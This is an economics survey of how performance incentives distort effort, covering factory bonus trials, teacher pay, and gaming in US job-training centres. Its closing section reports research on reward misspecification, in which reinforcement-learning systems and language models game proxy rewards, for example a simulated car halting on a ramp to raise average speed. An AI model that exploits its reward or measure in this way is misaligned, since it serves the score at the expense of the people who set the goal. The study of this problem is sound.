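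Employers chose which contract to offer, so contracts were not randomly assigned, although workers knew nothing about an employer beyond the terms. Some employers combined a piece rate with a high fixed wage, hoping that the worker would reciprocate with effort on the second task. Fehr and Schmidt estimated that employers had to raise the wage by about 62 tokens to get one more unit of that effort, and many of these employers lost money.

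### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

A discretionary bonus can reward only what the employer sees. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied 126 workers whose employers did not track the quality of each person's work. The workers packed or assembled clocks, alarm devices and parts for GPS units at five factories in Fujian province, China, between 2009 and 2012. The factories counted each worker's output, but they inspected at most 5% of the goods and did not record who made the faulty ones. Hong and colleagues hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and recorded each worker's defects by the hour.

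After a baseline period, every worker completed two rounds of six to eight hours in random order, one with a bonus and one without. Workers earned the bonus for each unit above an hourly target, which was on average 24% higher than normal output. The bonus came to about 40% of base pay. In the round without a bonus, workers received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard.

The bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% compared with the letter alone, and the defect rate rose by 72.4%. The letter also had an effect. It raised output by 9.4% over the baseline, and the main regression found no accompanying rise in defects. Workers could evidently go somewhat faster without making more mistakes, which suggests that they let quality slip because the bonus gave them a reason to. (Mistakes might also begin only at the higher speeds that the bonus produced.)

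The direction of the effect on defects is more certain than its size. About a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, and Hong and colleagues added a tiny number to every defect rate so they could take logarithms. A change from no defects to one in an hour then counts as a very large proportional increase. The raw averages show a smaller change. Workers made 1.2% of the possible mistakes with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

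Whether the bonus helped the factories depends on the cost of a defect. Taken at face value, the raw averages imply that a worker who made 100 units with 1.2 defects now makes about 116 units with 1.9. Assuming at most one defect per unit and leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the factory is worse off only if a defect costs as much as about 25 sound units are worth. That seems unlikely for a wall clock but possible for an alarm that fails to go off.

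The trial estimates the model's ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which is how much of one task the principal loses for each unit gained on the other. A 1% rise in output went with a 1.87% rise in the defect rate, or 2.86% when Hong and colleagues used only the changes in output that the letters and bonuses explain. So the two tasks are substitutes in these jobs. Finding the best bonus would also require knowing how much quality is worth to the factory, which the trial did not measure.

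### When someone can see the unrewarded work

Most earlier trials found no such loss of quality, and Hong and colleagues think this is because quality was visible. Hossain and List had tried output bonuses in one of the same factories, on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and quality did not suffer. Chetty, Saez and Sándor found that paying an economics journal's referees for prompt reports made them faster. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew their identities, were as good as before, but their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter. Lazear's study of workers who installed car windshields for piece rates had a similar safeguard, because installers had to replace defective windshields at their own cost.

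These comparisons fit the explanation well, but they involve different jobs and different people. A cleaner test would be to tell some workers in the same job, chosen at random, that inspectors are checking the quality of their work.

The model also needs another assumption to explain the pattern. If being seen earns a worker a constant amount of credit for each unit of quality, and the cost function is quadratic, the worker starts out with better quality, but a bonus on output reduces it by exactly as much as it would if the worker were unseen. Visibility makes the drop smaller only if the penalty for poor quality gets steeper as quality falls, for example because a manager overlooks small lapses and dismisses people for large ones. A steepening penalty works like a larger C₂₂, so each extra unit of output reduces quality by less.

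Sometimes performance on the unrewarded task even improves. Hong and colleagues cite a field experiment by Al-Ubaydli and others in which workers on a piece rate produced better work than workers on a flat wage. The piece-rate workers may have taken their pay scheme as a sign that the employer could check their work. In another experiment they cite, workers reciprocated a high piece rate with better quality, although quality did not affect their income. Neither response is possible in the 1991 model, where the pay rate affects the agent's earnings but not the agent's beliefs about the principal or feelings towards it.

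### What workers were paid before the trial

The average effects in the Chinese factories combine sharply different results from the three that normally paid an hourly wage and the two that paid by the piece.

| Normal pay | Output with letter, against baseline | Output with bonus, against baseline | Defects under the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | +21.1% | +50.1% | +97.0% |
| Piece rate | +1.2% (not significant) | +4.9% | No significant change |

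According to the abstract of the published version, by Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) under the same title, the loss of quality is statistically significant only for workers on a flat rate.

Hong and colleagues suggest that workers on piece rates were already producing close to their limit, while those on hourly wages could speed up considerably. Their model assumes that the marginal cost of output rises ever more steeply, so a bonus raises output less for workers who are already fast. With a quadratic cost function, a bonus would instead have the same effect on output whatever the starting rate.

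Each factory had chosen its base pay to suit its main products, so base pay was not random and the split could partly reflect differences between factories. Hong and colleagues tried to limit this by studying side jobs that needed little training, and managers told them that the two groups of workers did not differ fundamentally.

If their explanation is right, an experiment that finds no change in quality may miss harm from incentives already in place. The same model predicts that workers on a piece rate will have cut back on quality before the experiment begins. Adding a bonus then measures only the further loss in quality, which could be small even if the piece rate itself caused a large one. For the school board, a trial among teachers who already feel pressure over test scores could show little harm from a new bonus even if that pressure had already done a lot.

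Agents doing the same job may also respond differently to incentives. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment in which Fryer and Holden paid pupils for doing well academically. The low achievers neglected unrewarded work, but the high achievers did not.

### Paying teachers for exam results

The two best-known trials of the teacher example took place in Kenya and India. In Kenya, as Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) report in *Teacher Incentives*, a Dutch charity offered teachers prizes in 50 schools chosen at random from 100 that the education ministry considered especially in need of help. The prizes depended on a school's average score in the district exams. They ranged from bed linen to a suit, worth between 21% and 43% of a teacher's monthly salary, and 24 of the 50 schools won one. Every pupil enrolled at the start counted towards the average, and a pupil who missed a multiple-choice exam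 scored 15, less than the 25 or so that guessing would earn.

The charity also set its own exams, which did not count toward the prizes. The table shows the differences between the prize schools and the other 50. Test scores are in standard deviations, and a gain of 0.1 moves the median pupil to about the 54th percentile.

| Outcome | First year | Second year | Year after the prizes ended |
|---|---|---|---|
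| Score on the prize formula | +0.13 | +0.22 | +0.03 |
| District exam score of pupils who took it | +0.05 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Score on the charity's own exams | +0.05 | −0.02 | Not comparable |
| Share of pupils taking the district exams | +6.4 points | +7.0 points | −0.5 points |
| Share of pupils dropping out | −0.8 points | −0.8 points | +0.2 points |

About two-thirds of the second-year gain on the prize formula came from getting more pupils to sit the exams. These pupils were already enrolled, so schools could raise their average this way without teaching them anything more, but each family had to pay an exam fee of about two dollars. Pupils in the prize schools also gained more on multiple-choice questions, the usual format of the district exams, than on fill-in-the-blank questions, which suggests that teachers coached them in exam technique.

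Glewwe and colleagues also made unannounced visits and found that teachers in the prize schools were absent about a fifth of the time, as often as teachers in the other schools. Three-quarters of the teachers interviewed said they were setting more homework, but pupils' reports showed no difference. The only clear change was that the prize schools held more exam-preparation sessions in the evenings, at weekends and during holidays.

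These results allow a rough version of the test that follows from Baker's model, which compares the gain in true value with the gain in the measure when the reward changes. If the charity's exams stand in for true value, the second-year gains are −0.02 in true value and 0.22 in the measure, a ratio of about zero. The estimate is imprecise, and its margin of error extends to a gain of about 0.11 on the charity's exams, so each point gained on the prize formula could have brought as much as half a point of general learning. Because of this imprecision, Glewwe and colleagues could not establish that the effects on the two kinds of exam differed.

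The prizes did not reduce the teaching that earned no reward. The extra sessions were held outside school hours, so they took up teachers' free time more than lesson time. Teachers were also absent a fifth of the time, so there may have been little unrewarded effort for a prize to divert. When a teacher on a fixed wage does hardly any of the unmeasured task, incentive pay wastes effort but does little harm.

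The trial in India was larger. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2009), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, randomly assigned government-run rural primary schools in Andhra Pradesh to different schemes. The trial covered 500 schools and about 55,000 pupils, according to *Teacher Performance Pay* (2009), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Some schools had bonuses for individual teachers, others had bonuses for the whole staff, and a control group had neither. One further group received a cash grant and another received an extra teacher, so that the researchers could compare incentives with extra spending. Schools with incentives did better than schools that received extra resources of similar value, and Muralidharan and Sundararaman found no adverse consequences.

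In both countries the unrewarded measures did not fall, unlike in the Chinese factories with hourly wages. This does not show that teaching tasks are complements, because unrewarded work can also stay steady when tasks are independent or when there was little of it to begin with. A clear rise in unrewarded work would be better evidence of complements, provided that the pay scheme had not also changed how closely teachers thought they were being watched.

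The two trials differ on whether pupils learned more. Kenyan teachers responded to the prizes with the easiest ways of raising the score, which were getting more pupils to sit the exam and coaching them for multiple-choice questions. Shirking is therefore a poor explanation of the Kenyan result, even though the prizes went to whole schools, which can tempt a teacher to leave the work to colleagues, and the Indian results that held up most consistently came from bonuses for individuals. How much a bonus improves learning probably depends more on how many such shortcuts the exam allows than on who receives the bonus.

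### What short trials miss

The bonus round in the Chinese factories lasted about one working day, and workers knew that the scheme was temporary. Output stayed high throughout, but workers had only six or eight hours to discover which defects inspectors never catch, so the trial could understate the loss of quality under a permanent bonus. It could also overstate the loss, because people may rush for a day at a pace they could not keep up for a year.

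In longer experiments, people got better over time at doing what the measure rewarded. In the Munich game, some workers on piece rates chose effort levels of 3 to 5 on the second task in the early rounds, but almost none did so by the end. In Kenya, first-year gains were small and nearly identical on the rewarded and unrewarded exams, with no sign of narrow coaching. A gap opened only in the second year, after teachers had seen the prizes awarded. Part of that gap may have arisen because the charity changed its own exams that year from multiple choice to mostly fill-in-the-blank questions.

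The gains on the Kenyan prize formula disappeared once the prizes ended. Innovations for Poverty Action's summary, *Teacher Incentives Based on Students' Test Scores in Kenya*, interprets this as evidence that the exam preparation had little effect on learning. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because most of the gain came from higher exam attendance, which could not be expected to last without prizes. Among students who sat the exams, scores were still slightly higher a year later, though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

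The longest of these trials, Muralidharan's (2011) follow-up to the Indian experiment, had the most encouraging result. *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* found positive effects of individual bonuses for every length of exposure. Pupils who spent all five years of primary school under the scheme scored 0.54 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.35 higher in language than pupils in the control schools. Gains of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the distribution to about the 71st percentile in mathematics and the 64th in language. Five years is long enough for teachers to learn to game the tests, so the result counts against the idea that gaming always overtakes learning eventually. But the result covers only test scores, so it leaves open how the bonuses affected qualities that tests don't capture, such as curiosity.

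The size of the incentives matters as well as how long they last. The Kenyan prizes came to between 2% and 4% of a teacher's annual salary, and teachers whose schools won nothing kept their jobs and pay. An experiment that gives incentives to randomly chosen workers within a factory also can't reveal problems that affect the whole firm, such as customers who stop buying after too many faulty clocks, or managers who raise the target once everybody reaches it. Researchers can seldom randomise a threat to close a school or dismiss its staff, so most of the evidence on how people respond to such threats has to come from administrative records.

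## Records from schools, care homes and job-training programmes

In 1996–97 the Chicago public schools attached high stakes to pupils' test results. The economist Brian Jacob found that achievement in maths and reading rose sharply. He also found that teachers shifted away from low-stakes subjects such as science and social studies, placed more pupils in special education, and pre-emptively made more pupils repeat a year. *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011) describes his findings.

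Only the shift away from science matches the effect that Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled. Placing pupils in special education or making them repeat a year can change which pupils' scores count and when, so a school's average may rise even though nobody has learned more. Some teachers falsify the results. Jacob and Steven Levitt searched for cheating by looking for unexpected swings in test scores together with suspicious patterns in pupils' answers. Either can occur by chance, but cheating makes them occur together more often.

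Each response calls for a different remedy. If schools neglect science, a school board can test science or lower the stakes on maths. If they select their pupils, it can adjust scores for each school's intake, and if they cheat, it can supervise the exams. The board cannot tell from rising scores alone which remedy it needs.

Records like these cover years in which people adapt to lasting incentives, which short experiments miss. But a policy that covers a whole city leaves no randomly chosen comparison group, so some of the rise in Chicago may have had other causes. Researchers can also detect neglect only in unrewarded outcomes that somebody recorded, so they could not tell from Chicago's files whether teachers neglected curiosity as well as science.

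In 2002 the US federal government began to publish quality scores for each nursing home, but the scores left out some aspects of care that regulators already recorded. Susan Feng Lu found that homes improved on the published aspects and got worse on the unpublished ones, as the multitask model predicts when tasks compete for effort. Homes supply much of the data themselves, however, so part of the improvement could come from changes in reporting rather than in care.

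Published report cards on American hospitals led to a different response. David Dranove and colleagues found that hospitals treated less severely ill patients after the cards were published, and concluded that the cards had made people worse off overall. Heckman and colleagues' book counts this as misallocated effort, because each patient can be modelled as a task. But a surgeon who refuses the sickest patients, like the one in Prendergast's example, may treat the others as carefully as before.

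Staff teams at Jobcentre Plus, a British public employment agency, could earn bonuses on five targets, some of which the agency measured more precisely than others. The bonuses affected the number of people placed in jobs but had little effect on the less precise measures of quality. This fits a model in which staff put more effort into tasks that are measured more precisely. But because quality did not fall, the result is not evidence that the tasks compete for effort.

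### A programme with an independent estimate of true value

The richest records come from the US federal job-training programme. Under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 (JTPA), more than 620 local centres trained poor adults and young people, and centres that met performance standards received extra money. The true value of the training was how much more trainees earned than they would have without it. The main performance measure, however, was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre officially closed their case. Trainees who would have found work anyway counted as much as those who found work because of the training. The Department of Labor tried to correct for this by adjusting each centre's standard for its local labour market and the kinds of people it enrolled.

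In 1987 the average award was 7% of a centre's budget and the largest was 57%, according to *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011). Centres had to spend at least 70% of an award on training, and there is little evidence that managers used much of the rest for staff bonuses. Courty and Marschke suggest that managers still wanted the awards because a larger budget helped their clients and good performance figures helped their careers. Awards depended on averages, so a centre gained nothing by training more people with the same success rate.

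The department did not reward earnings gains directly because measuring them is slow and expensive. The National JTPA Study, an experiment at 16 centres, randomly assigned accepted applicants either to training or to a control group that could not enter the programme for 18 months. It took seven years and cost over $21 million, according to an estimate cited by Courty and Marschke (2003) in *Making Government Accountable*. No agency could do that every year for 620 centres, but the experiment lets researchers compare the performance measure with actual earnings gains.

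### Choosing the day to count

Centres could wait up to 90 days after training ended to close a case, and they used the delay to their advantage. They typically closed the case at once if the trainee had a job, on the first day of work if the trainee found one within the 90 days, and on the last possible day otherwise. This raised the average employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3% without any additional training.

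The same discretion mattered at the end of the financial year. Suppose a centre wins an award if at least 64% of the people whose cases it closes are in work. It has closed 200 cases, with 130 people in work, and ten more people have finished training without finding a job. The centre can close three of these cases and still meet the standard, so it saves the other seven for next year. If 150 people were in work, it could close all ten and still have a rate of 71%. If only 110 were in work, the award would already be lost, so the centre would close all ten and start the new year without them. Centres behaved in roughly this way, closing unemployed trainees' cases sooner when the centre was far above or far below the standard.

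If manipulating dates changed only the records, a department that knew about it could discount the figures. Marschke and Courty (2002), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, concluded that it also took resources away from training. Earnings gains were smaller at the centres that manipulated dates most, and smaller for people who trained in June, the last month of the programme year, when centres were also more likely to cut training short. The comparison between centres is weaker evidence than the comparison between months, because badly run centres might both train people poorly and manipulate more. If staff spent time manipulating dates that they would otherwise have spent on trainees, manipulation was a task that competed with training.

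### Testing whether a reward loosens the link

Most distortion is hard to observe directly. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *A General Test of Gaming*, propose a test that does not require researchers to know what the agents are doing. They estimate the correlation between the performance measure and true value before and after agents are rewarded for the measure. If the correlation falls, they infer that agents have found ways to raise the measure that do not serve the goal.

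Suppose training centres differ in how much they raise earnings, with a standard deviation of 1, and luck adds independent variation of the same size to the performance measure. The correlation between the measure and the centres' effect on earnings is then 0.71. Once centres are rewarded on the measure, they also raise it by gaming. If the amount of gaming varies across centres with a standard deviation of 2 and is unrelated to how well they train people, the correlation falls to 0.41.

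The test can miss distortion. If every centre inflates its figures by the same amount, the correlation stays at 0.71, as in Baker's exam-coaching example. The correlation can also fall without any gaming. If the reward brings the weaker centres closer to the stronger ones and halves the standard deviation of true value, the correlation drops to 0.45. Changes in the economy could move it too. *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, which applies the test to company profit measures, uses a difference-in-differences design to deal with economic changes and with firms choosing their own measures.

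Courty and Marschke applied the test to JTPA's follow-up measures, which recorded whether trainees had jobs about three months after the centre closed their cases. They found some evidence that these measures became less correlated with the programme's true goal once they counted towards awards. They describe this result cautiously, and it comes from one change in one programme. The department was also dropping another measure at around the same time, which could have altered centres' behaviour. The test alone makes distortion in JTPA plausible, but the evidence on closing dates is more direct.

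### Short-run measures and long-run gains

A performance measure can mislead a centre about whom to train as well as how. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?*, used the experiment to check this. An experiment can show a group's average gain from training but not one person's, because nobody is both trained and untrained. They therefore divided the adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by characteristics such as age, education and time since the last job. For each subgroup they estimated the gain from training and calculated the average performance measures, then checked whether the subgroups with the best measures had gained the most.

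The table shows how much the estimated earnings gain changes with the measure. Gains cover the first 18 or 30 months after assignment, and the figures in brackets are standard errors.

| Performance measure | Women, 18 months | Women, 30 months | Men, 18 months | Men, 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage when case closed, per extra dollar | −$578 (304) | −$1,730 (1,281) | +$465 (395) | −$1,406 (1,653) |
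| Share employed when case closed, per extra 10 points | −$12 (94) | −$207 (393) | +$254 (138) | +$367 (587) |
| Share employed 13 weeks later, per extra 10 points | +$151 (148) | −$187 (624) | +$258 (249) | +$1,872 (984) |

Heckman and colleagues conclude that the measures predict long-run gains very poorly and in some cases are negatively related to them. The evidence for a negative relationship is weaker than the evidence for poor prediction. No estimate in the table is as large as twice its standard error. Of the 32 relationships they estimated, including those for employment gains, one is negative and significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce one or two significant results among 32.

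The weakness of the relationship is harder to dismiss. The best of the measures explains about 12% of the variation in gains between subgroups, and most explain less than 5%. The subgroup gains are themselves rough estimates, so even an excellent measure would have explained only part of their variation. But four of the six other studies that Heckman and colleagues reviewed reached very similar conclusions. One of the two exceptions covered a programme that trained people only for home health care, where getting a job soon afterwards is probably a better sign of success.

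Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) explain why the relationship might even be negative. Good training can encourage people to get more training or schooling. They then earn less for a while and more later, so a centre that trained them well would look worse if their earnings were measured early.

Critics of the programme worried most about *cream skimming*, in which centres choose people who will look good on the measure over those who would gain more. But choosing people by the measure does little harm if it has little to do with gains. Heckman and colleagues assumed that training does not change how people rank by earnings, so that someone with median earnings after training would also have had median earnings without it. If so, women between the 20th and 90th percentiles of earnings all gained about $800 over 18 months, and those below the 20th gained nothing because they had no earnings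 either way. Choosing the women in the upper 80% who will look best on the measure therefore loses almost none of the gains, and passing over the bottom fifth would save money.

The subgroup comparisons, which do not need this assumption, give different results for men and women. Women on welfare gained $3,624 over 30 months, while other women lost $947, which would make cream skimming wasteful. Among men, those who already had a job when they applied gained most over 18 months, which would make cream skimming efficient. Overall, the effect on efficiency is small, and centre staff probably could not predict who would gain.

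Cream skimming also affects fairness. The law told centres to serve people who could benefit and who were "most in need", so a centre that turned away the neediest failed the second aim even if the programme lost nothing by it. In another chapter of the 2011 book, Heckman and Smith found that cream skimming only partly explained why some groups enrolled less often. Eligibility rules, lack of information and people's own choices also mattered.

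These results concern whom the centres chose and do not show whether the awards made staff work harder. Every centre in the experiment was already subject to the awards, so the experiment could measure the effect of training but not the effect of the awards. The JTPA evidence therefore cannot show whether the performance measures left the department worse off than a fixed budget would have. Burt Barnow and Jeffrey Smith reviewed the evidence and judged that the standards did little to increase the programme's effect on employment and earnings, while encouraging centres to game them. They also called the evidence incomplete on important points.

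### Two decades of revision

The Labor Department repeatedly changed its measures, and managers adjusted to the changes. Courty and Marschke's 2003 paper describes this as trial and error. The people who design a measure are far from daily operations and can't foresee every way to raise it, while local managers learn by using it.

| Rule | Problem it addressed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before JTPA: count trainees whenever the centre closes the case | None | Centres kept some unsuccessful trainees on the books for two or three years |
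| JTPA: close the case within 90 days of the last service | Indefinite delay | Centres chose the best day within the 90 |
| 1990: count employment about three months after closing | Quick placements with no lasting effect | Centres helped trainees keep their jobs until the count |
| 1990: stop rewarding a low cost per trainee employed | Too little long training | Centres offered more classroom vocational training |
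| 2000: count at six months and compare earnings before and after | Choice of easy clients | Little studied |

After the 1990 change, Courty and Marschke surveyed managers at the centres from the experiment. Nine of the eleven who answered the question said staff now followed trainees through the three months after closing. One centre called at weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13, and arranged counselling and job-search help for anyone who had lost a job. Another paid for childcare, transport and clothing, and stopped after week 13. Some of this help may have kept people in work for good. But if it took money from training that would have raised earnings more, the new rule had only made the centres focus on a date three months later.

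It is also not clear that a later count was a better guide to whom to enrol. Heckman and colleagues state that the measures taken after three months nearly always explained less of the variation in gains than those taken at closing, but their own figures show a decline in only 10 of 16 comparisons. Either way, there is little sign of the improvement the department hoped for.

Revising a performance measure can make results worse, as happened when the department dropped the cost measure. The department believed the measure discouraged long courses, and apparently it did, since centres then offered more classroom vocational training. But Marschke found that, of the main types of training on offer, this one raised earnings least and cost most, so earnings gains fell. Politics may also have played a part in the decision, because the companies that sold classroom courses had lobbied for the measure's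 removal.

Revising the measure worked in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model because the principal could see the state of the world at each review. The Labor Department saw job placements every year but could see earnings gains only through an occasional experiment. It could therefore correct the tricks it noticed more easily than it could tell whether training had improved.

The department's successor programme, under the Workforce Investment Act of 1998, tried to measure the value of training more accurately by comparing each trainee's earnings before and after. But people often enter training just after their earnings have dropped, and those earnings would have partly recovered without any help. A centre could therefore score well by enrolling people who had recently lost good jobs. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes, concluded that the need to meet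 performance levels might be the main factor in deciding who received services. When targets rise every year, a centre that does well early also makes its later targets harder to reach.

Courty and Marschke suggest counting employment on a random day within a long window, much as tax authorities audit returns at random. Centres would then have no date to aim for and would have to keep people in work throughout the window. They could still raise their figures by enrolling people who were likely to have jobs anyway.

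Some private firms allow for distortion when they write contracts. Michael Gibbs and colleagues examined the contracts of managers at car dealerships and found that the dealerships gave a measure less weight the more it discouraged cooperation or encouraged short-term thinking, in line with Baker's formula. The dealerships also added bonuses that depended on a superior's judgement, like those that worked best in Fehr and Schmidt's experiments, whereas JTPA's awards followed formulas.

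## Evidence from AI systems in training and in use

The Labor Department needed a seven-year experiment to check its performance measure against real earnings gains. Researchers who train an AI system in a simulation can make this comparison more easily because they write the true value function themselves, give the system a different objective, and record both throughout training.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts that an attribute the proxy omits will fall to its lowest possible value, which is below its starting level unless it started there. Other results can be mistaken for this one. An unrewarded quality may improve, but more slowly than the rewarded ones. A noisy proxy may overstate quality while quality keeps rising. True value may also fall from its peak but remain higher than it was before optimisation.

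### Nine faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: steering self-driving cars among human drivers, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained neural networks of very different sizes on each proxy, using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward.

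Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward than smaller ones, but with five of the nine proxies they earned less true reward. In one traffic task, the goal was short commutes and the proxy was the average speed of all cars. The system controlled a car trying to join a busy highway from a ramp. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little, while large ones learned to stop the car on the ramp. Suppose 19 cars are driving at 60 miles an hour and a merge would leave all 20 cars at 50. The average speed is 50 with the merge and 57 without it, even though the car stopped on the ramp never finishes its commute.

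The table groups the nine proxies by whether they left out a part of true value.

| Fault in the proxy | Number of proxies | Number where true reward fell as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a part of true value | 3 | 3 |
| Gave a part too little weight | 4 | 1 |
| Used a different measure of the same goal | 2 | 1 |

The three omitted parts were the political cost of social distancing, the price of insulin, and traffic away from the junction. Nine proxies are too few to establish a rule, and the result for the underweighted parts depends on how wrong the weights were. But the pattern fits the earlier recommender example, in which a complete list with moderately wrong weights did better than an incomplete one.

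In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the two parts of true value that were rewarded did well. The political cost got worse because people faced strict rules while they could see few signs of illness. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit per 4,200 units or so. The extra insulin prevented fewer visits than that, so the larger network's treatment cost more overall.

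These results show omitted attributes getting worse as a stronger optimiser pursues the others, which is the direction the theorem predicts. But they compare large networks with small ones, so they do not show that the attributes fell below their level before training. The clearest evidence over time comes from Riverraid, where the proxy gave smooth movement too little weight. With more training, true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell. The same fault had done no harm when Pan and colleagues made the network larger, so a proxy can be robust to larger networks but not to longer training.

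In four of the five harmful cases, true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size because the system switched to a different strategy. This is a problem for the remedy of revising the proxy at regular intervals, which works only if the system changes the world slightly between reviews. Pan and colleagues also tested programs that flag a suspicious system by comparing its actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. Each program they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

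Proxy reward also doesn't reliably show when true reward is falling. When the researchers gave the traffic system finer control over its cars, proxy reward stayed about the same while true reward fell. Most of the proxies correlated positively with true reward, including some that did harm, as one would expect from Baker's exam-coaching example. Correlation was still somewhat informative, since the most highly correlated proxies did no harm and average speed, the negatively correlated one, did the most.

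### The score and the quality of a language model's answers

Nobody can write a formula for the true value of a language model's answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the better one in each. Smaller reward models trained to predict these labels served as proxies, and the gold model's score served as the true value.

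The three OpenAI researchers optimised the proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

Let d be the distance the optimised model has moved from the original. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The gain in the gold score closely followed

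best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α sets how much the answers improve at first and β sets how quickly the gains disappear. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

The formulas also show when the answers become worse than the original model's. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Since d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, a designer would have to train for nearly three times the ideal length before the gain disappeared, if the formula holds that far.

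The point where the gain falls back to zero is even harder to reach with best-of-n. Choosing the best of n answers moves the model a distance of √(ln n − (n − 1)/n). If the peak is at d = 2, the designer needs about 148 answers to reach it and about 24 million to reach the zero point. A designer can therefore optimise far past the peak and still leave the principal better off than with no optimisation, as long as the gain stays above zero.

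### Noise and lost quality

Gao and colleagues separate two reasons why the proxy score might exceed the gold score. Suppose first that the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Choosing answers with high scores then partly selects for lucky noise. If V is the variance of true quality and N is the variance of the noise, each extra point on the proxy brings, on average,

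V / (V + N)

points of true quality. When the two variances are equal, half of every gain is an illusion. But the other half is real, so quality keeps rising with the score and never falls.

A decline in the gold score must therefore have another cause, or come from an unusual kind of noise. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the proxy fails on answers unlike those it learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may learn that more length is always better. They had seen optimised models write very long answers where short ones would have been better. They compare this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because a proxy that has learned only about length ignores the qualities that excessive length eventually harms.

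The comparison is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. No one deliberately removed a quality from the proxy, and the gold score is a single number, so it cannot show which quality declined. Larger reward models and more comparisons also made the decline milder. This would not happen if the judges overlooked a quality, because additional judgements would repeat the omission. The experiment rules out that problem by treating the gold model's judgements as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between what labellers choose and what people want is an additional source of error.

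Their results also differ from Pan and colleagues' on the effect of size. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, though two sizes are too few to establish the effect of size. One possible reason for the difference is that Pan and colleagues' networks learned their tasks from scratch, so size determined which tricks they could find, whereas both language models could already write fluent answers.

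Two remedies come out of the experiment. The first is the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Here it worked like stopping early, and the best gold score at a given distance did not improve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. The second is to collect new comparisons and train a new proxy from time to time. If the designer covers the distance in k equal stages with a fresh proxy for each, the reinforcement-learning formula becomes

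d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The peak then lies k times as far out and is k times as high. This is a calculated result rather than an empirical one, and it assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage. It must break down for large k. Fresh proxies also don't reduce the noise, which affects α.

The curve also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on the comparisons, and uses GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true value. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well too. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so the models probably exploited other features as well. How the curve depends on the amount of data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that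 Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons without finding an explicit law for its effect.

### How true value can rise and then fall

In Baker's linear model, true value cannot rise and then fall as the incentive gets stronger. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* how limits on what a system can do produce this pattern, even though the proxy and true value are both linear.

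A system's behaviour can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in the same space. As in Baker's model, the angle between the proxy and true value measures how well they agree. If the angle is below 90 degrees and the system starts inside the solid, optimising the proxy at first raises true value. Once the system reaches a face, it can improve the proxy further only by moving along that face, and this new direction may lower true value.

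For example, let true value be s₁ + s₂, the proxy s₁ and the constraint 2s₁ + s₂ ≤ 2. The angle between proxy and true value is 45 degrees. From (0, 0), the system raises s₁ until it reaches the boundary at (1, 0), where true value is 1. After that, raising s₁ by one unit requires lowering s₂ by two units, so true value falls by one. True value returns to zero at (2, −2) and goes below zero if the floor of s₂ is lower than −2.

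Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop optimizing the proxy. A designer who believes the angle is at most θ should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its fastest possible rate. In the example, the proxy gains 1 per unit of distance at first and about 0.45 along the boundary. With θ at 45 degrees, the cut-off is 0.71, so the designer stops at (1, 0), the best point on the path. If the designer wrongly believes the angle is at most 20 degrees, the cut-off is 0.34, and the system continues to the floor.

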